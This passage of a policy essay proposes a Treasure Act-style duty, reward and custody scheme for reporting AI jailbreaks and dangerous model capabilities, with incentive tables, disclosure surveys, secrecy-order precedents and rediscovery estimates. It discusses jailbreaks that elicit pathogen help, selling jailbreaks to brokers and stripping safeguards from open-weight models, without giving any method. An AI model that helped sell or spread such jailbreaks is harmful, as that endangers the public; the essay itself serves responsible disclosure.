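| Tell only the landowner and split a secret sale | £30,000 | £0 | £0 | −£60,000 | −£30,000 |
| Post photographs without reporting | £0 | £1,000 | £0 | −£9,000 | −£8,000 |
| Sell secretly | £60,000 | £0 | £0 | −£60,000 | £0 |
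| Keep it hidden | £0 | £0 | £0 | −£500 | −£500 |

The finder would do better by selling secretly than by reporting only if the chance of being caught were below 9.5%. Without a reward, that threshold would rise to about 30%. A reward therefore lets the law work with much less policing, which helps because the police know little about illegal detecting.

A finder who keeps a hoard of coins in a drawer is very unlikely to be caught, but the coins earn her nothing. To profit she has to involve other people, as the finders of the Herefordshire hoard did, and any of them could give her away.

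### The researcher's choice

Now suppose Parliament copied only the duty to report, with a £20,000 penalty for ignoring it but no reward or protection for the finder. One of the two researchers expects reporting to take 20 hours, which he values at £1,000. He also sees a 5% chance of legal trouble or lost accounts that would cost him £50,000.

| Option | Expected payment | Credit | Effort and legal risk | Expected penalty | Total |
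|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report to the office | £0 | £1,500 | −£3,500 | £0 | −£2,000 |
| Tell only the developers | £1,000 | £1,000 | −£4,500 | £0 | −£2,500 |
| Publish the jailbreak | £0 | £5,000 | −£5,000 | −£18,000 | −£18,000 |
| Sell it | £20,000 | £0 | £0 | −£40,000 | −£20,000 |
| Say nothing | £0 | £0 | £0 | −£200 | −£200 |

The duty drafted earlier allows a finder to tell the developers, so he faces no penalty for doing so. Saying nothing is his cheapest option because he puts the chance of detection at only 1%. At that rate, the penalty would have to exceed £200,000 to make him report. Alternatively, the office would have to catch more than one silent finder in ten.

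A Treasure Act-style law would struggle to make finders report. A researcher who finds a jailbreak can delete the text and be no worse off than before. The developers may still have his conversations on their servers, and if somebody else later reported the same jailbreak, an investigator could search for earlier users. The investigator would then have to prove that the researcher had realised, or should have realised, what he had found. If the researcher had tested a model on his own computer, there might be no record.

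Selling a discovery is riskier than staying silent because the buyer knows about it and could be an undercover police officer. But finders would do better to sell than to stay silent if the chance of detection fell to about 10%, so the police would still need to watch the places where people sell jailbreaks.

### What security researchers say

Self-interest alone doesn't determine whether real finders report. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions* describes a 2016 survey of 414 security researchers, organised through the agency. 92% of respondents usually told the product's maker or a coordinating organisation about a flaw, 4% usually published it, and 4% usually told nobody.

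Just 15% of respondents expected payment, while 53% expected an acknowledgement and 70% expected regular updates on the flaw. The threat of legal action might stop 60% from working with a company to disclose a flaw, they said. More than a quarter had published a flaw because the company missed a deadline for responding. The respondents were volunteers who had probably dealt with disclosure before, so they may have been more cooperative than most finders.

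Many hackers have withheld a flaw at some point, though they may usually report what they find. In HackerOne's *The 2020 Hacker Report* (2020), nearly two-thirds said they had done so, and 38% blamed threatening legal language. In *The 2021 Hacker Report* (2021), 50% said they had withheld a flaw. Their reasons included a company that had been unresponsive or difficult before (27%), the lack of a reporting channel (27%) and the lack of a bounty (19%).

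The lack of a reporting channel is still a problem. Bugcrowd's *Inside the Mind of a Hacker* (2026), based on more than 2,000 responses, found that 65% had withheld a vulnerability because they had no clear way to report it. Reporting channels are even less clear for AI researchers. Longpre and colleagues say developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report, and they think this confusion is one reason people post jailbreaks on social media.

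Surveys differ on how much money motivates hackers, though the results may not conflict. In Bugcrowd's *Inside the Mind of a Hacker* (2023), 75% named non-financial factors as their main motives. In 2026, 74% chose "financial gain" as a reason for hacking, and only 29% chose recognition, but respondents could choose several reasons, so money need not have been their main one. In the same 2026 survey, 85% said reporting a critical vulnerability was more important than making money from it, though they may have overstated this because a bounty company was asking.

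In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, Akgul and colleagues (2023) had 159 bug hunters rate what encouraged or discouraged them. The hunters rated money as the greatest benefit, followed by learning. They rated unresponsive companies as the greatest difficulty, with a weight of 0.130, and legal threats as the second-lowest, at 0.028. Under the researchers' model, the chance that a hunter would rate unresponsiveness as worse than legal threats is 0.130 ÷ (0.130 + 0.028), or 82%.

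Legal fear may still matter. The respondents already took part in bounties, many of which offer a safe harbour, and they ranked that protection fourth out of ten benefits. People who were too frightened to take part were not surveyed. Even so, an office that replies promptly might get more reports than one with a large budget for prosecutions.

### What a bigger reward buys

In July 2024 Google raised its top reward for the most important vulnerabilities in one bounty from $31,337 to $101,010. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) compared the six months after the increase with the year and a half before it. Most of them work for Google, which gave them unusually good data.

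| Type of vulnerability | Average payment | Number a month | Extra reports for each 10% rise in payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical severity | Up 230% | From 9.9 to 15.3 (up 55%) | 2.4% |
| Reported with exceptional quality | Up 157% | From 1.5 to 4.7 (up 211%) | 13.4% |

There was no comparable increase for Google bounties whose rewards had not changed, so the money probably explains much of the difference. The number of people sending their first report each month stayed about the same, but a small group of newcomers was very productive, and experienced hunters moved to more valuable targets.

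The study can't separate people who searched harder from people who reported something they would otherwise have kept. That distinction matters for a treasure law because a reward can pay people to search, whereas a duty to report has no effect until they find something.

Most bounty payments are modest. HackerOne (2026) counts $89.1 million in payments and 92,194 valid reports in the year to June, an average of under $1,000 a report. Companies took an average of 62 days to fix a flaw, down from 135 two years earlier, but the backlog of unfixed flaws more than doubled.

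Brokers offer finders far more than TrendAI's hacking contests, which pass vulnerabilities to the makers for repair. The contests pay $150,000 to $250,000 for taking over a phone. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* reports that Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, offers $5 million to $7 million for a way to take over an iPhone without the owner doing anything. Brokers offer 20 to 40 times as much as the contests for phone vulnerabilities, but only two to five times as much for those in home routers.

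Google paid about $17 million in bounties in 2025, according to ForkLog, which would have bought only two iPhone attacks at Crowdfense's top price. Bounty programs cannot outbid brokers for the most valuable vulnerabilities, but people keep reporting to them. Some may have moral objections to where a vulnerability could end up if they sold it to a broker, and others have found something that brokers don't want.

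TrendAI's listed prices cover phones, browsers, servers and routers, but not jailbreaks. A jailbreak would probably be worth less to a broker than a flaw in a phone, because a developer can block a jailbreak for everyone without waiting for users to install an update. A public reward of £100,000 might therefore compete fairly well with brokers' offers.

Offering money might backfire. Feldman and Lobel (2010), in *The incentives matrix*, ran experimental surveys of more than 2,000 employees and found that rewards sometimes reduced reports of lawbreaking. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2017), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, found the opposite in a laboratory experiment, where cash made people significantly more likely to report and did little to weaken their other motives. Both studies concern employees informing on their own organisations. Outside finders don't owe the developer an employee's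 loyalty, so they have less reason to feel uneasy about taking a reward.

### Five kinds of finder

An academic who wants to publish cares most about credit. Suppose a paper on the jailbreak would be worth £10,000 to her career, and waiting 90 days would give a rival a 10% chance of publishing first. The wait would then cost her £1,000 on average. The office could remove much of that cost by giving her a dated receipt proving she was first.

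She may also worry about how the developer will react. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) reports that developers have targeted AI researchers over their work, and that some researchers were told to redact their findings. Piao and colleagues also mention academics who faced hostility for disclosing flaws. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue that fear of breaking the terms of use most affects people without contacts at the companies. They were campaigning for a safe harbour, along with more than 350 signatories of an open letter, but their point is plausible. A student at a small university can't phone the head of safety before reporting, as a well-connected professor can.

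The paying customer finds things by accident. She might be a microbiologist who uses a model every day and could lose an account she needs for work. In the 2016 survey, 17% of respondents described themselves as accidental finders. Wang and her co-authors suggest that people like her need enough money to make reporting worth the trouble, but that more money makes little difference. That would explain why Google's larger rewards did not bring in more newcomers, although no one in the study was asked about their motives. A duty to report would not help much if she had never heard of it, but a short form and a promise that she could keep her account would probably help.

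Hobbyists are harder to predict. In June 2026 a hobbyist using the name "bikini" began publishing ways to exploit vulnerabilities in open-source software, eventually more than 30, without warning its maintainers. Bikini had used OpenAI's tools to automate the search for vulnerabilities. *Researcher Explains Release of Undisclosed Zero-Day Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) reports that bikini had been through coordinated disclosure before, but thought that publishing live vulnerabilities was the best way to help people learn and draw them into the field. An analyst told Poireault that attackers were already exploiting the most serious vulnerability.

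A larger reward might not have changed bikini's mind. A penalty could have more effect on a finder who publishes than on one who stays silent, because publication is easy to notice, though the authorities would still have to identify whoever was behind the pseudonym. Once old jailbreaks no longer worked on any current model, the office could also publish them for hobbyists to learn from.

A criminal who plans to use a jailbreak will ignore the duty to report it, since he already intends to commit a worse offence. Someone who sells a jailbreak, unlike someone who sells a hoard, still has it afterwards and could report it the next day to collect the reward as well. Buyers who expected this would pay less, because the developer would soon fix the flaw. Even so, the law should make anyone who sells a discovery repay the reward, and prosecutors should concentrate on sellers.

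Some finders are firms that run AI agents. The security company XBOW used a public OpenAI model to help build an attack on Google's Chrome browser in six days, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026). The attack, worth about $250,000, combined three vulnerabilities that Google has since fixed and let the attacker run code on Windows. For a firm that sells security testing, the publicity may be worth as much as a bounty.

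Such searches are becoming very cheap. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* puts the AI cost of finding one critical Chrome vulnerability at $43 in July and $4 in September. Xint sells such searches, so it has an interest in impressive figures. *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the CEO, Kara Sprague, expects routine discoveries to earn less as automated tools make them easier to find. In HackerOne's survey, 68% of researchers said AI had pushed them towards more complex bugs with higher bounties.

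When discoveries are easy to make, delaying a report is also risky. If there is a 2% chance each day that someone else will report the same jailbreak, a finder who waits two weeks has only about a 75% chance of still being first. Rewarding only the first person to report would encourage finders to report quickly.

A duty to report suits these firms better than anyone else. They have staff who can learn the rules, records of what their agents did, and employees who might tell the office about a concealed discovery. If concealment carried a £1 million penalty and a 10% chance of detection, the expected penalty would be £100,000, far more than the cost of sending a report.

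### Would a duty stop people from looking?

Someone who never tests a model has nothing to report and can't be penalised for failing to report it. A duty to report could therefore discourage careful people from testing models. The draft set out earlier adds to this problem by holding testers to a stricter standard than ordinary users. A tester who saw an alarming answer might close the window instead of checking whether it was part of a pattern, and a university's lawyers might forbid the research.

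Suppose, for illustration, that a hobbyist has a 1% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in a weekend of testing. If reporting it would leave him £2,000 worse off, the duty to report lowers the expected value of each weekend's testing by £20. That is small, but people who fear prosecution may not weigh the risk by its probability.

Nobody seems to have measured whether a duty to report makes security researchers search less. The nearest evidence is a survey about threats, *Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026), which covered 90 researchers and 22 journalists who work on cybersecurity. Among the researchers, 52% had received a legal threat. Fear of threats had affected the work of 44% of all respondents, including some who had never received one. Some respondents had dropped a line of research.

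The same survey also gives reason for optimism, since 63% of the respondents who had received legal threats did not retract or change their work. However, the sample was small, and people who had received threats were probably more likely to answer. A company's threat meant to silence a researcher is also very different from a law requiring researchers to report.

The duty could even make some research easier. If a contact at a developer asked an academic to keep quiet, she could reply that the law required her to tell the office. Most security researchers already report what they find, so a duty would change little for them. Metal detectorists have had a duty to report since 1997 and the hobby has survived, although they also may receive a reward and have a local archaeologist to help them.

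A duty to report with no protection for finders would probably deter some people. These would tend to be conscientious people, because careless people wouldn't know about the duty and criminals would ignore it. The deterrent effect should be slight if a report could not be used against the finder and the penalty for an honest mistake were small or nil.

### Duty, reward or help?

We can also use the researcher's sums to compare policies. In the table below, his share of the reward is £50,000 for a universal jailbreak and £2,500 for a narrow one. He has a 50% chance of being paid and discounts the payment by 10% for delay. A safe harbour cuts his legal risk from £2,500 to £500, and a short form with someone to answer questions cuts the cost of his time from £1,000 to £250.

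| Policy | Reporting a universal jailbreak | Reporting a narrow jailbreak | Saying nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty alone | −£2,000 | −£2,000 | −£200 |
| Reward alone | £20,500 | −£875 | £0 |
| Duty and reward | £20,500 | −£875 | −£200 |
| Safe harbour and help | £750 | £750 | £0 |
| All of them | £23,250 | £1,875 | −£200 |

A duty to report is not enough on its own to make the finder report either the universal jailbreak or the narrow one. A reward gets only the universal one reported, and adding a duty to the reward changes neither decision. Safe harbour and help are enough to get both reported, even though they pay him nothing, because reporting was only slightly unattractive to begin with.

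That result is fragile because a British safe harbour could not stop an American company from suing him or closing his accounts. If his legal risk fell only to £1,500, reporting would be worth −£250 and he would keep quiet. The government would therefore need the developers to promise the same protection, perhaps in exchange for a lower levy. A reward for serious discoveries would make the result less dependent on those promises and give people a reason to search.

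The figures also leave out conscience. Someone who would give up £2,000 to see the jailbreak fixed would report under any of these policies, and the surveys suggest there are many such people. Safe harbour and help should come first because they make it easier for these people to report. The duty would mainly affect firms, sellers and people who publish working jailbreaks, all of whom are easier to catch than a researcher who deletes a file.

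## Should a public body hold the discovery?

A finder who hands over a hoard no longer has it, but the two researchers in the invented case could give a public body their jailbreak and keep a copy.

Crown ownership of a gold cup keeps the cup safe and stops the finder from selling it, because there is only one cup. A public body could store a jailbreak safely, but the finder and anyone else with the text could still sell or share their copies, so the law would also need to require them to keep it secret.

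The office that receives reports could ask the researchers to delete their copies, but it couldn't check that they had, and the researchers would need the jailbreak to test the developers' fixes. They might be glad to give up the transcripts, since possessing detailed answers about pathogens could get them into trouble under terrorism law.

### Secrecy orders

Under the US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, a defence agency can ask the patent office to put a secrecy order on an application if publication would harm national security. The inventor then can't publish the idea, sell it freely or get a patent. An order lasts up to a year, and officials can renew it repeatedly. An inventor who breaks it can lose the right to a patent, be fined up to $10,000 and be imprisoned for up to two years. Inventors can claim compensation for losses caused by an order. Throughout the 2010s, more than 5,000 orders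 were in force at any time.

Some of these orders bind people who never worked for the government. In 1978 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, obtained orders against a Wisconsin computer scientist's cipher device and a voice scrambler that a group of private inventors had designed. Officials withdrew both orders within months, after the inventors complained publicly, but inventors who drew less public attention might have waited much longer.

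The UK's Patents Act 1977 contains a similar power, which also covers inventions whose publication would endanger the public. So a British secrecy rule for biological jailbreaks would have some precedent.

Inventors tell the government about their ideas because they want patents, so someone who fears a secrecy order can avoid it by not applying. This weakness would matter more for AI, where a researcher who expected years of enforced silence might delete a jailbreak and report nothing. This is a good reason to keep the restriction in the draft duty to 90 days and to make the office persuade a court before extending it. The American patent secrecy law lets the officials who want secrecy renew it themselves.

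### What a public body could do with a report

The best argument for custody is that each finder sees only part of the problem. A public body with access to a dozen companies' models could test the two researchers' jailbreak on all of them in an afternoon and warn every company affected. It might also notice that a student in Leeds and a security firm in Texas had reported the same underlying weakness, which neither finder could have known.

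Companies sometimes warn each other, but a company that has just fixed its own model has little commercial reason to help a competitor fix another.

The coordinator that O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2024 would warn developers and also pass noteworthy reports to "defenders", meaning anyone who could analyse or reduce the danger, to give them as much time as possible to respond. If a model turned out to give real help with a pathogen, the defenders might include public health agencies and companies that make DNA to order, which could screen orders more strictly. The developer could retrain its model, but it couldn't screen DNA orders or do the work of a public health agency.

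Most defenders don't need to see the jailbreak. A DNA company needs to know which orders to watch for, and a hospital needs to know which symptoms to look for. The office could therefore brief many people while showing the jailbreak itself to very few.

However, warning many people at once may prompt hurried repairs that cause new failures. In November 2026 the US suffered a run of technical failures that stopped flights and disrupted banking and communications. Starks (2026), in *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*, reports that officials found no evidence of cyberattacks, and that several members of Congress blamed the rush to repair flaws that AI had uncovered. A hurried fix to an AI model would cause milder problems, such as a filter that refuses harmless questions, and the developer can correct these for everyone the next day.

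### Theft

A public body that collected working jailbreaks would be an obvious target for thieves. The standard cautionary example is the NSA, which found a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows and kept it secret so that it could break into computers. According to the *Washington Post*, the agency used the flaw for more than five years.

A group called the Shadow Brokers obtained the NSA's tool and published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, reportedly after the NSA warned it, but many organisations hadn't installed it. In May a program called WannaCry used the tool to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, locking their files and demanding payment. It disrupted about a third of hospital trusts in England. The British and American governments blamed North Korea.

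An office for AI discoveries could do better. It would have no reason to keep a flaw for five years. Once a developer fixed a model on its own servers, customers would not need to install an update, and a stolen jailbreak would no longer work, at least on that model.

The number of discoveries at risk at any time depends mainly on how quickly developers fix them. Suppose the office receives 30 serious discoveries a year. If each takes three weeks to fix, the office will hold about two unfixed discoveries at any time (30 × 3 ÷ 52 = 1.7), but if each takes a year, it will hold 30.

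A correct answer about a pathogen stays correct after the developer blocks the jailbreak that produced it, so a thief who stole the researchers' transcripts might still find them useful years later. The office should store the answers separately from the jailbreak and destroy them as soon as its biologists and any tribunal have finished with them.

### The PHP leak

Secrets also leak without being stolen. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, were preparing to fix two critical flaws. For one of them, PHP's security team opened a confidential advisory on 27 August, began work on the proposed fix on 25 September and finished it on 18 October (Daubois, 2026, *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*). Everyone who knew was supposed to stay quiet until 22 October.

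The flaws nearly stayed secret until the planned release. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that their official reference numbers began to circulate online on the afternoon of 20 October. That evening Calif, one of the firms that had reported the flaws, mistakenly published a video of its attack working. It deleted the video, but copies had already spread. Another security firm, watchTowr, publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. The PHP team brought the release forward by a day.

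The people who broke the embargo did so for different reasons. The forum user who broke it first didn't know about the restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. The software company Chainguard shipped fixes to its customers early, and its chief executive defended this by citing reports that attacks had begun. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, thinks those reports are unconvincing, but Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October, four days before the fix. If that is right, secrecy had already failed to keep attackers out.

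A penalty might have made watchTowr hesitate, but it would not have prevented the accident or deterred a person who had never heard of the embargo.

The leak also left the public with bad information. Daubois says the rumours were right about how serious the two flaws were but got most of the details wrong, and that the most widely repeated advice protected against only one of them. An office that holds secrets should have a short public warning ready in case one leaks.

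The PHP flaw was especially hard to keep secret because the distributors who package the language for users had to be told early enough to prepare the fix. Fewer people need to know about a jailbreak. If three companies run the affected models, it might be enough to tell a few dozen people at those companies and the office.

The same episode also offers an argument for custody. A PHP developer had spotted one of the two flaws in 2024 while fixing something else. Nobody had a working attack, and each possible repair would have caused problems of its own, so the security team spent months unable to agree on one. The PHP Foundation, which funds the language's development, called the delay "a structural failure" and blamed the team's way of making decisions and its lack of resources. No outsider was in a position to ask why a known flaw was still there two years later, but a public body with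 a list of open cases and a deadline for each could have asked.

### Would the state use what it held?

Governments want to keep some flaws secret for their own use. The US decides which to keep through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in November 2017, six months after the WannaCry ransomware attack. An agency that learns of an undisclosed flaw submits it to a board of officials from about ten departments and agencies, including the NSA and the CIA. The board considers how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm it could do, and how useful it would be for spying, police work or military operations. It then decides whether to tell the maker, and reconsiders its decision every year if the government keeps the flaw secret.

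The results are mostly secret. The government has said it disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in the 2023 financial year, including ten it had considered in earlier years, but it has not said how many it kept secret. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, described a similar process in 2018 and said it starts by assuming that disclosure is best, but the public cannot check how often it decides to disclose.

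Spies would probably have little use for a jailbreak that gets answers about pathogens, especially if their government could ask a friendly developer for a model with fewer safeguards. They would be much more interested in a vulnerability that let them take over other people's AI agents, because an agent that reads a foreign minister's email is as attractive a target as the minister's phone.

Since September 2021, China has required companies to tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology about vulnerabilities in their products within 48 hours of learning of them. The rules also forbid people to give unpublished vulnerabilities to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. *Sleight of Hand* (Atlantic Council, 2023), by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, traces how the ministry shares reports with bodies linked to China's intelligence service. Microsoft said in 2022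 that Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws, and that the new rules were a likely reason. Microsoft inferred this link from timing, and it has a stake in the matter because the hackers attack its products, but the sharing that Cary and Del Rosso describe makes the link believable.

The rules only encourage outside finders to report to the ministry. But in late 2021, the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported a grave flaw that one of its engineers had found in widely used American open-source software. The engineer had told the software's maintainers. Finders may conclude that reporting to the ministry is sometimes mandatory in practice.

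These rules create a problem for a British office. Suppose the researchers' jailbreak also worked on a Chinese company's model. If the office warned the company, and the rules covered flaws of this kind, the Chinese government could have a working jailbreak for three American models two days later. Without a warning, the company's users would remain exposed. The office could warn the American companies first and wait until they had fixed their models before warning the Chinese company.

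That exception should cover only the order in which warnings are given. A British law should have no equities review, because finders are unlikely to trust an office that might keep their discoveries for spying. The law should require the office to tell every affected developer and to get a judge's permission for any delay. It should also forbid the office to give a working discovery to an intelligence agency, except to help defend against an attack. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's main source of advice on cyberattacks, is part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency, so the statute would need to distinguish defence from spying.

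### Gold Eagle

The US opened Gold Eagle, a public clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, in July 2026. President Trump ordered its creation on 2 June, according to the White House (2026). The Treasury Department leads the clearinghouse and runs it with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, and the Department of War, which includes the NSA.

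People report vulnerabilities they have found with AI through VINCE, an online platform run by the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses the CERT Coordination Center. Software helps to check the reports, remove duplicates and rank the rest, and the centre can contact the makers of the affected products. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* adds that engineers from government and industry work on the fixes. When the clearinghouse launched, officials were still building a way to share the vulnerabilities without leaking them.

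Gold Eagle is voluntary and coordinates repairs without ordering companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). It supplements ordinary disclosure and covers software vulnerabilities, as the law firm Wiley explains in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). The two researchers' jailbreak would fall outside its stated purpose, though the CERT Coordination Center has published a notice about jailbreaks.

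Gold Eagle has shown few results so far. At its launch, the White House said it had begun taking in vulnerabilities but gave no figures. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reported that its value was still unclear a month later. No count of repaired flaws seems to have appeared since.

Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, told Cybersecurity Dive that the CERT Coordination Center doesn't have enough analysts for a programme of this size, so reports might wait for weeks or months. She also thinks the Treasury lacks the trust that CISA and the centre have built with researchers over decades. In *Gold Eagle*, published by her company, Luta Security, she asks why a hacker would attack a thousand organisations when one "bug jackpot" would do. Luta advises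 organisations on these processes, so she has a commercial interest, but she also says a well-run clearinghouse would be valuable.

Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, told Cybersecurity Dive that informing people about a vulnerability and what to do about it was an important job for government. But Alex Stamos, the security chief of another software company, said there was no need for the government to step in.

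Companies also worry about the consequences of reporting. A lawyer quoted in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) warned that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. A 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information gives some protection, but it was due to expire at the end of September. The House of Representatives approved an extension to 11 December, according to *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026). Few companies would build a reporting process on protection that Congress renews a few months at a time. Global Finance reports that an older federal scheme for exchanging threat information has 87 non-federal participants, down from 252 in 2020.

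A clearinghouse can also receive findings faster than they are fixed. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses AI to search other people's software for vulnerabilities. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings by early September, of which Anthropic had listed 2,736 in its public ledger and software makers had fixed 202. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported that only 217 had been fixed by November. Not every finding will be a real vulnerability, but a great many real ones remain unfixed, and somebody has to keep them secret.

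An AI office would have an easier job in this respect. Most of those vulnerabilities are in programs that volunteers maintain in their spare time, whereas a handful of rich companies with engineers on call build the frontier models.

### Will somebody else find it?

Secrecy protects the public only while no attacker has made the same discovery. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often people independently find the same software flaw. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied about 200 flaws that a private group had kept for its own use, and estimated that outsiders found 5.7% of them within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris looked at more than 4,300 flaws, mostly in browsers and phones, and put the figure at 15% to 20%. Their estimate may be higher partly because so many people search those products for flaws.

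If the daily chance of rediscovery is *r*, the chance that someone else finds the flaw within *t* days is 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>. The table applies this formula to both studies and to a hypothetical case in which AI tools have raised the daily chance to 2%.

| Rate of rediscovery | After 14 days | After 90 days | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year | 0.2% | 1.4% | 5.7% |
| 20% a year | 0.9% | 5.4% | 20% |
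| 2% a day | 25% | 84% | Over 99.9% |

At either of the 2017 rates, keeping a discovery secret for 90 days does little harm and usually works. If the chance of rediscovery is 2% a day, somebody else will probably find the jailbreak within 90 days. Most people who find it might be harmless, but if only one in ten meant harm, the chance that an attacker would find it in that time would still be about 16%, which is alarming if the jailbreak gives help with a pathogen.

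Nobody knows which row describes jailbreaks. As far as anyone knows, nobody exploited the PHP flaw for two years after a developer first noticed it, and then more than one firm reported the pair in 2026. Garrity's count includes only two findings that the ledger marks as duplicates, but software makers had dealt with so few of the reports that this is weak evidence of little overlap. AI tools have made searching much easier since 2017, so the old rediscovery rates are probably too low.

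The number of jailbreaks also matters. Schneier has argued that fixing a flaw does most good when flaws are scarce, because an attacker who loses one may not find another. If a model has hundreds of universal jailbreaks, as research cited by Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggests some do, hiding one barely slows a determined attacker. The developer needs to see as many jailbreaks as possible so that it can repair the weakness they share. Frequent rediscovery is therefore a reason to prefer a body that passes reports on within hours to a vault.

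### Models that nobody can recall

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and run it. They can release a corrected version of an open-weight model, but they can't change the copies people already have. Users can also remove the safeguards by training the model a little further.

A jailbreak that works only on such a model therefore rarely needs much secrecy, because people who want the model without its safeguards have other ways to get it. But in 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues showed that jailbreaks developed on open models could also work on commercial chatbots. The office should therefore keep a jailbreak of an open model secret until it has tested the jailbreak on the models that developers can still repair.

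A dangerous capability is much worse in an open-weight model, because no company can withdraw it. If the researchers found that such a model gave real help in starting an outbreak, websites could stop hosting the file. That would make the model harder to find, but every existing copy would still work. The office could tell the developer not to publish a stronger successor, and it could brief the defenders. A warning would be more valuable to them than in any other case, because they would be the only protection left.

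If the dangerous capability is in a hosted model, the office can keep quiet until the fix is in place and then publish. With an open model, there is no natural point at which to end the secrecy. The office might have to choose between staying silent for years, while other users find the same capability, and publishing, which would let criminals know which file to download. A warning that names the kind of danger but not the model would be a reasonable compromise for the first few months. After that, the chance of rediscovery would make silence harder to defend.

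### What could the office disclaim?

The Crown disclaims more than half of treasure finds, and the disclaimed finds normally go back to the finder or landowner. When the discovery is information, there is nothing to give back, so disclaiming it would mean lifting the secrecy rule and letting the finder publish.

Most reports would be simple to handle. Under the arrangement proposed earlier, AISI would test discoveries. If it finds that a trick produces nothing more harmful than rude limericks, the office should say so within days and let the finder publish it. The same goes for a jailbreak that no longer works on any model.

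The office might also disclaim a discovery by accident. If it had a backlog, the draft duty's 90 days could pass before anyone read the report, and the finder would then be free to publish a working biological jailbreak. A safer rule would automatically extend the restriction by 30 days if AISI has not finished its tests, and require the office to explain the delay to the court. Automatic extensions might tempt the office to be slow, so there should be only one.

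Mistakes would also be harder to put right. A museum that passes up an important brooch may be able to buy it at auction ten years later, but nobody can take back a jailbreak once it is on the internet. Before lifting the restriction, AISI should test the discovery on all the models it can reach, including unreleased ones where developers allow it, because a trick that is harmless today may unlock something worse in the next model.

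A refusal to disclaim also reveals information. If the office usually releases reports within a week, a finder still under restriction in the third month can guess that the discovery is serious, as can anyone who knows he made a report. The office could reduce this problem by releasing harmless reports in monthly batches, though finders would have to wait a little longer.

### Four ways to hold the researchers' jailbreak

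Suppose the two researchers' jailbreak works on the three models they tested and on two they didn't. Under **full custody**, they would send the office the working text and the transcripts. AISI would run the text on every model it could reach, find that it also works on the other two, and warn all five companies.

**Escrow** would keep the text sealed until there was a reason to open it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir showed in 1979 how to divide a secret into pieces so that, for example, any two of three people can recover it but one alone learns nothing. The office, a court and a university could each hold a piece of the key. If each had a 5% chance of being hacked in a given year, and the three risks were independent, the chance of a thief getting at least two pieces that year would be about 0.7%. But AISI couldn't test the jailbreak without unsealing the text.

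The office could instead keep a **register without technical details**, listing the models, the kind of harm, the date and whether each company had fixed the problem. The text would stay with the researchers and the developers. The office could still press a slow company for a fix and connect similar reports, but it would have to ask someone else to do the testing needed to find the two extra companies.

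With **no custody**, the researchers would write to the three companies they knew about and hope for the best.

| Option | Would the two other companies get a warning? | What could a thief take from the office? | Could the office check the fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full custody | Yes, after AISI's tests | Every working jailbreak it holds | Yes |
| Escrow | Only if two keyholders open it | Nothing usable from one keyholder | Only after opening it |
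| Register | Only if someone else tests their models | A list of which models are weak, and at what | No |
| No custody | Probably not | Nothing | No |

The best option changes over the life of a discovery. Every report should be on the register from the first day. AISI should also take full custody of any universal jailbreak or suspected dangerous capability, keeping it on computers with no internet connection while AISI tests the models and the developers repair them. In this case that might take three or four weeks. AISI would then destroy the transcripts and put the jailbreak in escrow, so that it could check later models for the same weakness. Narrow jailbreaks could stay with the finder and the developer, with only an entry in the register, unless the developer disputed or ignored the report.

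The researchers would keep their own copy throughout and stay bound by the secrecy rule until it expired or the office lifted it. If one company still hadn't repaired its model after 90 days and the office asked the court for more time, the office should have to tell the court what it had done to get the model fixed.
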